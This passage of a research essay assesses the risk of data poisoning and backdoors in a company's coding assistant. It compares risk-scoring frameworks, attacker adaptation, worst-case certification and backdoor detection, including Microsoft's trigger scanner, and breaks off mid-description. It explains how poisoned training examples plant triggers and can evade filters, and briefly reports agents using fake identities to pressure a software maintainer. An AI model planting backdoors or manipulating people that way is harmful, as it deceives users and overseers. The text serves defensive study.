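Contact frequency is how often a potential attacker comes into contact with the asset. The probability of action is the chance that the attacker then acts against it, and motive would affect this probability. Vulnerability is the chance that the attempt causes a loss, or, in FAIR's terms, that the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defences.

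Suppose that 10,000 people a year post code in places where a company collects training data, that one in 10,000 of them tries to plant a backdoor, and that 2% of attempts cause a loss. The company should expect 0.02 losses a year, or one every 50 years. If a stronger motive led nine in 10,000 people to try, expected losses would rise to 0.18 a year, or one every five or six years. The risk is proportional to the probability of action, so it falls to zero if nobody has a reason to act.

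Poisoning doesn't fit the definitions perfectly, because the Open Group holds that contact must come before action, as when a burglar reaches a door and then decides whether to force it. Someone who posts poisoned code acts first, and contact happens later, if the company's crawler arrives. The example avoids this problem by counting everyone who posts where the company collects. This is a reasonable fix, but it leaves the analyst to estimate how many of those places the company will use.

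A more serious problem is that the standard assumes its risk factors are independent, although the attackers most likely to act may also be the ones who pay for better access. If half of a group has a 10% chance of acting and a 10% chance of succeeding, and the other half has no chance of either, the true chance of a successful attack, averaged over the group, is 0.5%. Multiplying the group's average chance of acting (5%) by its average chance of success (5%) gives 0.25%, half the true figure. An analyst can mostly avoid this error by splitting attackers into what The Open Group calls threat communities and estimating each separately, so that states and hobbyists aren't averaged together.

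FAIR also lets an analyst estimate the number of attempts directly, so the analyst doesn't have to put a number on motive.

### CVSS and SSVC

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The nonprofit FIRST owns CVSS, and its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the base score as worst-case severity that doesn't depend on any particular system. The base score covers factors such as whether an attacker can work remotely and how much damage the flaw allows, but not the attacker's identity or motive.

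Users can refine the base score with information about threats. In version 4.0 this mostly means exploit maturity, or how far methods of attack have developed. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* keeps this measure and retires two others from the same group, which covered available fixes and confidence in the report. If a user leaves the threat measures blank, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification assumes the highest severity, so a company with no information about its attackers gets the same score as if it had confirmed the most severe threat.

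The security firm Rapid7 (2023) stresses that the base score measures severity and that companies shouldn't use it alone to assess risk. It also notes that only the base metrics were used in practice before version 4.0, partly because working out the optional ones takes time and money.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. In the version from the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2022), analysts consider whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how it would affect essential services and public well-being. Their answers lead to one of four outcomes. "Track" and "Track*" mean fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, with closer monitoring for "Track*". "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing it sooner, and "Act" means involving leadership and fixing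 it as soon as possible.

In the test case, we assume that the backdoor gives an attacker limited control, that an attacker could automate the whole attack, and that the possible harm to services and people is medium. Whether the attacker is a criminal or a spy, the tree leads to Track if there is no sign of exploitation or only a public demonstration of the attack, and to Attend if there is credible evidence that attackers are using it.

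The tree records what is happening now and makes no predictions, which is a sensible way to avoid guessing about motives. It works less well when evidence is scarce, because CISA doesn't allow "unknown" as an answer and the analyst has to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. For poisoning, few past events have been confirmed.

Definitions also bring motive back into the score. CERT/CC's *Exploitation* page, from the Carnegie Mellon centre that maintains SSVC, counts exploitation as active only when "real attackers" are using the method in the wild. If a researcher plants live poison in public code and tests the trigger on a company's assistant, whoever scores the case has to decide whether the researcher is a real attacker.

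### Methods made for machine learning

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) adapts NIST's concepts to the systems that companies use to train and run models. Older tools treated a training data file like any other file. Bitton and colleagues point out that an attacker who changes the training data can influence the model's decisions, so the damage can spread well beyond the computer where the file is stored. They extended an existing tool that maps how an attacker could move through a network, so that it also covers steps such as tampering with training data.

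One method describes attackers by their access and knowledge, but not their motive. It lists eleven kinds of access, from tampering with what a sensor picks up to controlling the whole training pipeline. To score severity, it uses the analytic hierarchy process, a standard technique, to turn security experts' rankings of attack attributes into weights.

A more recent method comes closer to considering who the attacker is. For Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, the owner of a system picks one threat actor, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider, and fills in a questionnaire with that actor in mind. Software then ranks the possible attacks. For each attack it calculates:

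likelihood = feasibility × success rate

FRAME calculates feasibility by multiplying the questionnaire's answers about what the attack requires, such as the ability to change training data, and rescaling the result logarithmically to between 0 and 1. It takes the success rate from published experiments on similar systems. If an attack can work both digitally and physically, FRAME calculates the likelihood of each version and combines them into the chance that at least one version succeeds. It then multiplies the likelihood by an impact score and by ten, which gives a score of at most 10.

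Shapira and colleagues recognise that actors differ in their objectives, but none of the formulas includes motive. FRAME's likelihood is the chance that an attack would work if somebody tried it. This corresponds to the second half of NIST's likelihood and leaves out the first half, the chance that somebody will try.

In one of FRAME's own examples, an online shop has a model that scores product reviews, and the threat actor poses as a buyer to post fake ones. FRAME's top threat covers both boosting one product's reviews and damaging another seller's. A seller promoting a product and a rival sabotaging it have the same access, so they get the same score. That's probably fine for choosing defences, since the same filter could catch both.

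### The test case under three methods

The table scores the test case for four possible authors, using invented inputs. The event is that the author plants the coding examples in public code within the next year and the company trains on them. The impact inputs describe the same missing permission check for all four. For NIST's likelihood that the attack starts, the table uses the lowest rating among the three characteristics, following the guide's advice that an adversary who lacks any of them won't attack. The later steps use NIST's example tables.

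| Input or result | Researcher | Protester | Criminal | State service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NIST:** capability | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Very high |
| Intent | Very low | Low | Moderate | High |
| Targeting | Very low | Low | Low | High |
| Likelihood that the attack starts | Very low | Low | Low | High |
| Likelihood of harm once started | Low | Low | Moderate | High |
| Overall likelihood | Very low | Low | Low | High |
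| Impact | High | High | High | High |
| **NIST risk** | **Low** | **Low** | **Low** | **High** |
| **OWASP:** skill | 9 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Motive | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Opportunity 7, size 9, ease of discovery 3, ease of exploit 3, awareness 9, intrusion detection 8 (total) | 39 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| Likelihood (average of eight) | 6.5, high | 5.75, medium | 6.5, high | 7.1, high |
| Loss of confidentiality 6, integrity 7, availability 1 (total) | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
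| Loss of accountability | 1 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Technical impact (average of four) | 3.75, medium | 5.25, medium | 5.75, medium | 5.75, medium |
| **OWASP severity** | **High** | **Medium** | **High** | **High** |
| **CVSS 4.0:** remote attack, low complexity, no special conditions, no privileges, no user action, high loss of integrity in the model, low loss of integrity in other software, no other loss | Same | Same | Same | Same |
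| **CVSS base score** | **8.7** | **8.7** | **8.7** | **8.7** |

NIST's method rates the researcher as the least likely of the four to attack, because researchers have no hostile intent and no particular target. OWASP's method gives the researcher the same likelihood as the criminal, because both are skilled and both might gain something. Neither result matches the public record, in which people demonstrating weaknesses have been among the most active.

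Protesters have been active too, and an assessor who started from past activity might rate them highly likely to try. With the other inputs unchanged, NIST's tables would then raise the protester's risk rating from low to moderate. The low rating depends on how the assessor combines the three scales, which NIST doesn't prescribe.

OWASP's impact score also depends on whether an attack can be traced to someone. The "loss of accountability" factor is 1 if the company could fully trace the attack to an individual and 9 if the attacker would be completely anonymous. The researcher in the table signs the files, which lowers the impact score. Tracing an attack may help a company recover its losses or stop the next one, but the signature doesn't make customers with insecure software any safer.

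### Is one point too little or too much?

Motive is one of eight equally weighted factors in OWASP's likelihood score. Raising it from 1 to 9 with the others fixed raises the average by one point. Reading "motive" as conviction instead of reward could alone raise the protester's likelihood in the table from 5.75 to 6.75, which would move it from medium to high and raise the overall severity to high as well.

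One point is too small a difference at the extremes. A group that scores 9 on everything except motive, where it scores 1, still averages (7 × 9 + 1) ÷ 8 = 8, which is high. A company's loyal engineers are a bit like this, since they have the skill and access to poison its data but no reason to do it. Without a reason, a deliberate attack is very unlikely regardless of skill, so a very low motive score should make the whole score low, as it does with FAIR's multiplication.

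For most of the cases an analyst would have to score, though, too little seems to be known to justify a one-point difference. "Possible reward" and "high reward" are five points apart on the motive scale, and nobody has good data on what criminals earn from backdoored coding assistants. A guess about the reward can push a risk over a rating boundary and change what the company fixes first. Multiplication makes this worse, because overestimating the probability of action tenfold also overestimates the risk tenfold.

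OWASP allows users to change the weights. Doubling the weight of motive would increase the effect of the same change to about 1.8 points, even if the motive score were a bad guess. It is probably better to use motive to rule out groups with no plausible reason to attack, then run the calculation with both a low and a high motive score for each remaining group. If the risk stays in the same band, the company doesn't need to agree on an exact motive score.

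### What supports the weights

The weights mostly rest on judgement. NIST offers its scales as examples for organisations to adapt. OWASP assumes that all factors matter equally and suggests adjusting the scores until they match the ratings of a team of experts, which doesn't establish that the experts are right.

Averaging itself may not make sense. A 2021 University of Oslo lecture uses OWASP's method as an example of a calculation that needs empirical support because the arithmetic may not be well defined. The scores rank the options, but nothing guarantees that the step from 1 to 4 in motive means as much as the step from 6 to 9 in skill. CERT/CC makes a similar point about SSVC. Active exploitation is worse than a public demonstration, but subtracting one from the other is meaningless. SSVC avoids such arithmetic by using a decision tree, which needs only the categories.

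FRAME draws on more data than the other scores. Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract success rates from papers published since 2010, then checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8. But 56% of the papers are about computer vision, and published success rates may be higher than an attacker would achieve against a company's own system.

The FRAME paper also tested its rankings on six real systems. The people who worked on each system agreed with FRAME's list of top threats, and three outside experts gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. This is weak evidence, because all of them had seen FRAME's answers before giving their own, and it's easy to agree with a plausible list. A better test would have had the experts rank the threats first and then compared the two lists.

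FAIR is easier to check in principle. The Open Group wants estimates expressed as ranges, such as a 10% to 20% chance of an event within a year, which a company can compare with what happens. For an event as rare as a successful backdoor, that comparison could take decades.

Even good weights wouldn't help much if two analysts gave the same attacker different scores. NIST warns that experts who rely on their own experience could produce significantly different results unless each level has a clear definition or good examples, and it recommends writing down the reason for each score. Intent seems especially prone to this problem because its levels combine two factors, and one can be high while the other is low. A company could test for the problem by having two analysts separately score the same description of an attacker. If one rates the intent low and the other high, the company's ranking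 depends on which analyst does the scoring.

### Scoring poison that someone has already found

Everything so far has concerned an attack that might happen. Once an analyst has found the examples in the training data, the chance that they got there is 1, and a large part of the calculation disappears. In simplified form, the risk before a find is:

expected loss = P(planted) × P(learned) × P(trigger used) × harm

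Each probability here is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose the chance that someone plants the examples this year is 2%, the chance that the model learns the backdoor is 10%, the chance that someone then uses the trigger is 50%, and the harm would be $2 million. The expected loss is $2,000. If the analyst finds the examples in the data of a model that is already in use, the 2% becomes 100% and the expected loss rises to $100,000. If a test then confirms that the model responds to the trigger, the 10% also becomes 100% and the expected loss rises to $1 million. These figures are invented too, but any attack that was unlikely beforehand will have a much higher expected loss once the examples are found.

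Before assessors find poisoned data, they use motive mainly to estimate whether anyone will plant it. Once they find some, a low motive score is no longer a reason to relax, because either someone had a reason to plant the data or it got there by accident.

NIST's method can account for this change if the assessor sets the likelihood that the attack starts to very high and leaves the other inputs in the table unchanged. The risk from the researcher and the protester then rises from low to moderate, the risk from the criminal rises from low to high, and the risk from the state service stays high. The risk still depends on who the attacker is, but less than before.

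OWASP's method is harder to adapt, because the original attacker's skill and motive still count toward the average after the attack has taken place. The analyst can avoid this by treating the backdoor as the weakness and scoring the people who might use it. They may not include the person who planted it, since a thief could copy a researcher's trigger.

Motive can still help estimate the chance that someone uses the trigger. A researcher probably won't use it against customers, and a criminal probably will. But the most innocent origin could easily have the highest chance of use. If the examples came from the programming course, the "trigger" is an identifier that thousands of students type for ordinary reasons, and the model may respond with insecure code every day.

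Suppose the analyst gives a 50% chance to the accident, 30% to a researcher and 20% to a criminal, and thinks the trigger would be used in 90%, 10% and 60% of those cases respectively. The overall chance of use is 0.45 + 0.03 + 0.12 = 60%. Proof that a researcher did it would lower that chance to 10%, but proof that a criminal did it would leave it at 60%. Establishing the motive can therefore change this part of the estimate a lot or not at all, depending on which motive it is.

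The harm depends more on the company's customers than on the attacker. NIST describes an approach to risk assessment that starts with the adversary and works out the impact from the adversary's intent. It warns that any single starting point can bias the results and suggests adding a second, such as the assets at stake. For a backdoor in a coding assistant, that means finding out which customers use the code and what the missing check would have protected. The same flaw could end up in hundreds of programs. NIST advises treating repeated harm as one event and rating the combined impact, which might move the test case from high to very high without any new information about the attacker.

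SSVC needs the least adjustment because its first question is already about the present. If the company's records show that someone has used the trigger to attack a customer, exploitation is active and the chance of use is 1, so only the harm is left to estimate.

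## When attackers adapt to the defence

The scoring methods estimate how likely an attack is, then keep that estimate fixed while the company decides what to protect. A fixed estimate works for hardware faults and careless homework, which don't react to a new filter, but a poisoner might. If a company stops training on web comments, someone who planned to use them can start a website instead, or apply for a job with a contractor who writes training examples.

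NIST's risk guide has a name for this, threat shifting. NIST defines it as adversaries changing something about their intent or targeting to avoid or overcome the safeguards they perceive, and lists four forms it can take. In data poisoning they might look like this:

- Time: the attacker posts harmless code for a year to build up trust before posting the poisoned files.
- Target: the attacker picks a smaller AI company that filters its data less carefully.
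- Resources: the attacker pays for more accounts or more skilled help.
- Method: the attacker gives up on public posts and bribes someone who works for a data supplier.

According to NIST, sophisticated adversaries tend to take the easiest route, and the benefit they expect influences when and how much they change their approach. So motive can affect both whether attackers try at all and what they do after a company blocks their first route.

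### Cox's objection to the risk formula

Several methods for protecting US infrastructure from terrorists have relied on the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence” for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, argued that such methods can lead to money being spent in the wrong places. One problem is that the formula leaves out connections between its factors. If attackers watch the defence, reducing the vulnerability of one target can increase the threat to another.

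Suppose a company trains its coding assistant on code from a public site and on examples from a contractor. One attacker will poison one of these sources this year, with a probability of 0.8 for the public site and 0.2 for the contractor. Neither source has any protection, and an attack on either causes a loss of $10 million. The total risk is 0.8 × $10 million + 0.2 × $10 million = $10 million.

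The company can afford to secure one source completely and chooses the public site. If the probabilities stay fixed, the remaining risk is 0.2 × 10 = 2. But if the attacker sees that the public site can no longer be used and turns to the contractor, the probability there rises to 1 and the risk returns to 10, the same as before the company spent the money.

Some attackers who would have used the public site will probably move to the contractor, while others will give up. If m is the chance that such an attacker moves, the remaining risk is 2 + 8m. Suppose the same money could instead halve the chance of success at both sources, leaving a risk of 5 wherever the attacker went. Securing only the public site would then be better only if m is below 3/8.

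The company therefore needs only a rough estimate of m, and motive can help it make one. A thief who only cares about getting the backdoor into the model will probably switch to the other route if he has the means, but a protester who wants to be seen poisoning public code probably won't. The programming course whose homework caused the problem by accident will never switch, because it wasn't trying to reach the model.

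### What the attacker knows

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses invented examples to explain why keeping a defence secret helps only partly. In one, a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker reads the ranking and chooses the third attack, because the defender will have prepared for the top two and the bottom two probably won't work. That choice makes the ranking wrong. A less confident attacker might copy whatever the defender considers most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would prove correct.

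Poisoners can often study a company's defences, though few will ever read its internal risk assessment. The filters for some open training sets are public, so an attacker can test poisoned pages against them before posting anything, as Graf and colleagues did in their experiments on web comments.

Another of Brown and Cox's examples shows why this kind of research matters. An attacker can choose between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, cutting the deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success and therefore prefers B, so the defender should protect B's target heavily.

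Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker goes ahead with B. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Lightly protecting both targets now saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for heavily protecting B. The defender's estimates of success were right, but the attacker learned whether B would work before choosing.

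The best defence in this example also depends on the attacker's motive, although Brown and Cox don't vary it. Suppose an attacker who can't do any research wants to kill as many people as possible, rather than just to succeed. With B heavily protected, the attacker would choose plan A, which would kill an expected 300,000 people, over plan B, which would kill an expected 60,000. Lightly protecting both targets instead would limit the expected toll to 120,000.

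Records of past attacks can also mislead a defender. Brown and Cox imagine one type of attack, A, that has succeeded 46% of the time and another, B, that has succeeded 11% of the time. Strengthening the defences against A no longer looks sensible once the defender separates the attackers by skill.

| Attackers | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
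| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is easier for both groups and looks harder only because unskilled attackers made nearly all the attempts on it. Pushing attackers from A to B would roughly double each group's success rate. A company could make the same mistake by comparing web comments, which anyone can post, with contractor data, which mostly skilled people would try to poison.

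Cox's 2008 paper, as quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, recommends models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each defence before choosing one. Brown and Cox are more doubtful about prediction. When the defender can't tell what the attacker knows, they recommend listing all the attack probabilities that fit the available facts and choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. In the example of the two data sources, that means halving the attacker's chance of success at both, because the worst result is then 5 instead of 10. Machine learning researchers have developed both ideas further.

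### A budget instead of a motive

In worst-case design, the defender sets a budget, which is the number of training examples an attacker could alter, and asks how much damage anyone could do within it. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, answer this question exactly for small models. They solve the following problem:

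maximise J(θ̃), where θ̃ = M(D̃) and D̃ is in T(D)

D is the clean dataset, and T(D) is the set of all datasets the attacker could produce by altering at most n examples in D. The training procedure M produces the model θ̃ from the altered dataset D̃. J measures the attacker's success, for instance by counting the model's errors on a test, so defining the attack requires the attacker's objective but not their motive.

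Sosnin and colleagues write the whole training run as a set of constraints. Each training example has a variable that equals 1 if the attacker alters it and 0 otherwise, and these variables can add up to at most n, the maximum number of examples the attacker can alter. Other constraints reproduce every training step and the final test. A solver then searches for attacks, and each one it finds shows that at least that much damage is possible. A separate calculation gives an upper limit on the damage, and if the two are equal, the defender knows the exact worst case.

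The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and the order in which the examples will be used in training, so watching the defence gives the attacker no advantage. The guarantee also covers accidents that affect no more than n examples.

Its main drawback is the computing time it needs. All the experiments used models with a single linear layer. For a dataset of 100 points in two classes, the solver could prove the exact worst case within its one-hour limit only for up to five changed labels. With six or more, it still gave a valid upper limit on the worst case. Each guarantee also applies to only one random starting point and one order of the data, so a company that retrained with a different starting point would need a new guarantee. Sosnin and colleagues describe how to extend the method to backdoors but don't test this. They call their work a proof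 of concept, and the method can't handle models close to the size of a coding assistant.

Other guarantees take less computation but are looser. On the same small datasets, earlier methods that calculate only a ceiling could guarantee no more than 0% accuracy, which is true of any model. Another approach splits the data among many models and combines their predictions by vote. If 101 models each train on a separate slice, five poisoned examples can change at most five votes. This works for larger models, but it requires training and running all 101.

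The defender still has to make a judgement about attackers to choose n. Five might be a reasonable budget for a contractor whose work the company checks closely. It would be far too low for text from the public web, where Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor. A strongly motivated attacker may also pay for a larger budget. An attacker who finds the training data too well protected could instead edit the finished model or hide instructions in a web page that the assistant looks up. The guarantee doesn't cover these attacks because neither uses any of the budget.

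### Giving the attacker uncertain preferences

Adversarial risk analysis tries to predict the attacker's choice from what the attacker might want. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), proposes it as an alternative to game theory, which most earlier research in the field had used. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, by Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), explains that game theory generally assumes each side knows what the other wants. The paper also argues that game theory leads to expensive defences because it assumes opponents will do the most damage possible, while real opponents are often less ruthless or less calculating.

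Suppose the company chooses a defence d and the attacker can see it. The attacker's expected gain from an action a is:

Ψ(d, a) = Σₛ U(d, a, s) × P(s | d, a)

The sum covers each possible outcome s. U is how much the attacker values that outcome, after subtracting the cost of the attack, and P is how likely the attacker thinks it is. Motive enters through U. The analyst doesn't know U or P, so instead of single values, the analyst gives each a range of possible values with probabilities attached. The predicted chance of an action is then the chance that it turns out to be the attacker's best option:

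p(a | d) = Pr[a has the largest Ψ(d, a) of all the available actions]

A computer can generate thousands of possible attackers, find the best action for each, and count how often each action is the best one. The company repeats this for every defence it is considering and chooses the defence with the best expected result for itself.

This example uses the same two data sources with new invented numbers. Poisoning the public code costs the attacker 1, and bribing someone at the contractor costs 6. Each attack has a 50% chance of success, and a successful attack costs the company 10. Securing the public code would cut the chance of success there to 10%.

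The analyst considers two possible attackers. A criminal gains only if the attack succeeds, and success is equally likely to be worth any value from 0 to 25. A protester gains 3 in publicity from poisoning public code, even if the attack fails, and up to 10 more if it succeeds. Bribery has to stay secret, so it brings the protester no publicity.

If the company secures the public code, a criminal who values success at 20 expects to gain 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1 by staying there and 0.5 × 20 − 6 = 4 by moving to the contractor, so the criminal moves. A criminal who values success at 5 expects to lose from either attack and gives up. The table gives the results over the whole range of values.

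| Attacker and defence | Attacks public code | Attacks contractor | Doesn't attack | Company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal, nothing secured | 92% | 0% | 8% | 4.6 |
| Criminal, public code secured | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2.6 |
| Protester, nothing secured | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5.0 |
| Protester, public code secured | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |

Before the company secures its public code, criminals and protesters both nearly always attack it. Afterwards, half of the criminals switch to attacking the contractor, while the protesters keep attacking the public code. An analyst who kept the old attack probabilities would correctly predict a loss of 1.0 from the protester, but would predict only 0.92 from the criminal, barely a third of the true figure.

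In a worst-case analysis, by contrast, securing only the public code has no benefit, because the worst attacker goes to the contractor instead and still causes an expected loss of 5.

The weakness of adversarial risk analysis is that the analyst has to make up the ranges. If success could be worth up to 50 to the criminal, the chance that the criminal moves to the contractor rises from 50% to 75%, and the expected loss after securing the public code rises from 2.6 to 3.8. *Adversarial classification* (2018) also treats the attacker's appetite for risk as unknown, which could matter for an employee deciding whether revenge is worth a prison sentence. If the company keeps its filters secret, the analyst must also guess what the attacker believes about them, and *Insider threat modeling* (2019) treats those beliefs as random too. Banks and colleagues admit that all versions of the method take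 significant effort.

The method is useful partly because it can treat accidents and attacks differently. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) models the attacker as making a decision and unintentional threats as chance events. In the test case, the probability assigned to the programming course would stay fixed, while the probability assigned to the thief would change with the defence.

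The worst-case and probabilistic approaches can also be combined in one model. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) replace a single worst-case attack with a probability distribution over attacks. Standard worst-case training is the special case where one attack has all the probability. In their experiments, training against a distribution could also protect a model from kinds of attack it hadn't seen. But they studied inputs that an attacker alters after training, and it's an open question whether the result holds for poisoned training data.

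### Do worst-case attackers exist?

Researchers have long complained that worst-case studies assume unrealistic attackers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked at papers on defending models from tiny changes to their inputs. Those papers often used the example of a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. They searched for a real system where an attacker would need changes too small for people to notice, and didn't find a convincing one.

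They treat poisoning as a separate problem and weren't criticising research on it, but a similar question applies about whether the attacker has an easier option. A thief who wants insecure code in a company's software could try to slip it into an open-source library that the company already uses. Poisoning a coding assistant makes sense only if tampering with the library is harder, or if the thief wants to reach many companies at once.

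Apruzzese and colleagues summed up the complaint in 2022 as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." Computing a gradient here means calculating how each small change to an input would affect the model's output, which many published attacks do. Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't identify a real attacker who had done this, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the lack of evidence that real attackers use gradients against systems that detect network intrusions, and argues that most defences against such attacks take a lot of resources for little benefit.

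Even attacks on real products may be weak evidence about real attackers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published "real-world" attacks and finds that some wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wanted. Academics carried out others without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to carry them out.

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, asking whether outsiders could reach their training data and models. They found that all six attacks they considered, including poisoning and backdoors, were relevant in practice. But research on poisoning usually assumed that attackers could alter an unrealistically large share of the data. Grosse and colleagues still don't dismiss the threat, because some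 attacks need only a small share.

Their survey may not apply well to large language models. They recruited people through social media, personal contacts and online communities, and excluded anyone who worked only with tools like ChatGPT. Few companies in 2023 let strangers add to their training data, whereas a company that trains on the public web does so by default. The share of training data that is poisoned may also be the wrong thing to measure, given Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more.

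Much of the disagreement comes from assuming a very powerful attacker in both guarantees and risk estimates. The assumption is safe in a guarantee, since whatever stops that attacker also stops weaker ones, though the company may overspend. In a risk estimate, it exaggerates the danger. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, assume an attacker with full knowledge and call this the natural benchmark for vulnerability to an informed attacker. That's reasonable for a benchmark, and they note that a defender could use the same method to audit a model. But the benchmark doesn't measure how many such attackers there are.

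Defenders also reply that an attack which is implausible today may become easy. Gilmer and colleagues themselves accept that researchers should consider hypothetical future threats, though they want them to favour real ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the slogan about gradients by suggesting that an attacker could do without them, trying random changes and keeping the best, but it assumes this about attackers without testing it.

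AI agents make the reply more convincing for some kinds of attack. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent used fake identities to press a software maintainer, work that would take a person a lot of time. Agents could similarly write and post thousands of poisoned files. They don't make every attack easier, though. Someone who bribes a contractor's employee still has to find a willing person and risk prison. A company preparing for future attackers should therefore worry most about routes where the main obstacle is skill or labour.

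### Choosing an approach for each data source

Fixed probabilities are good enough for accidents, and for attackers who can't or don't want to switch to another route. The company should update these probabilities when its data changes, but it has no reason to expect that a new filter will make careless programming teachers switch to the contractor route.

Worst-case design suits small datasets that the company controls, such as its fine-tuning examples, especially when a backdoor would do severe damage. No one can yet certify a large coding assistant exactly, but the company can still limit an attacker's budget. It could accept at most 50 examples from each contributor, then test that limit by planting 50 poisoned examples in a copy of the data and training a model on it. If this attack works, the limit is too high. A failed attack doesn't prove the limit is safe, because a cleverer attacker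 might do more damage with 50 examples. The company should also consider whether several contributors might work together, since that would multiply the budget.

Worst-case analysis is less helpful for public code and web text, because a determined enough attacker can nearly always find another way in. Adversarial risk analysis is better for deciding how to divide a limited budget among these sources, provided that the analyst tries several ranges for the attacker's preferences. In the numerical example, securing the public code reduces the expected loss by 4 if the attacker is a protester and by 2 if the attacker is a criminal, or by only 1 with the wider range of values. If the work costs 0.5, it is worth doing in every case, so the company doesn't need to know the attacker's motive. If it costs 3, it is worth doing only against the protester, so the company needs evidence about who is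 likely to attack before spending the money.

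## What motive can and cannot add to detection

A company that has divided its budget among data sources still doesn't know whether any of them already contains poison. To find out, it can look for odd training examples, reconstruct a trigger from the finished model, test how the model behaves, or check where the data came from. None of these methods uses the attacker's motive. A guess about motive can still affect where the company looks first, which helps if the guess is right but can leave poison undiscovered if it's wrong.

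### Odd training examples

To find odd examples in a training set, an analyst gives each example a suspicion score, usually with the help of a model trained on that set, and inspects or deletes the examples that score highest. Detecting backdoors requires some assumption about the data or the attack, so each method assumes that poison leaves a particular kind of trace.

*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) starts from an existing method for detecting poisoned images. The method multiplies every pixel value in a picture by each whole number from 2 to 12, producing 11 brighter copies. A classifier's answer for a clean picture usually changes as the picture gets brighter, while its answer for a poisoned picture tends to stay the same because the trigger is enough to produce it. The score is the share of the brighter copies that get the same answer as the original.

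Brightening pictures to find poisoned ones can miss triggers that disappear when the picture gets too bright, and can wrongly flag clean pictures whose dark objects stay recognisable. Pal and colleagues' version learns to focus on the part of the picture that matters for the backdoor. It often beat earlier methods, improving the average AUC (here the chance of ranking a poisoned example above a clean one) by about 4% to 36%.

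They also checked what nine earlier methods require from the user. Four need a separate set of examples known to be clean, and six need the user to choose the score above which an example counts as poisoned, including one that needs both. The analyst in the test case may have no code known to be clean and no idea how much of it is poisoned. A guess about the attacker could easily influence the cutoff score, since an analyst who expects a lot of poison will probably set it lower.

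Some recent poisons also escape detectors based on language models, as *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, work out mathematically what makes a backdoor effective. In their model, the attacker adds the same trigger η to a share ρ of the training inputs and relabels them. The training data is then a mixture:

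μ_poisoned = (1 − ρ) × μ_clean + ρ × μ_backdoor

The backdoor's effect depends on the proportion of poisoned data (ρ), the size and direction of the trigger (η), and the distribution of the clean data. It doesn't depend on the attacker's motive. For a trigger of a given size, the most effective direction is the one in which clean examples become rare fastest. An effective trigger therefore tends to put poisoned examples where there are few clean ones, which should help a search for unusual examples. The search can still fail, because for some kinds of clean data even a tiny trigger can work.

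### Microsoft's scanner

A company that downloads a finished model usually has no training data to search. In February 2026 Microsoft released research on a scanner for this situation, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner takes the model's files and produces a ranked list of possible triggers and a verdict. It assumes that the trigger is a fixed piece of text and that the model has memorised some of the poisoned examples. It has four steps:

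1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, then records what the model writes. It does this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It cuts those strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
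4. It tries the ten most suspicious sequences on more prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

The third step gives each candidate sequence x a score, averaged over the prompts p:

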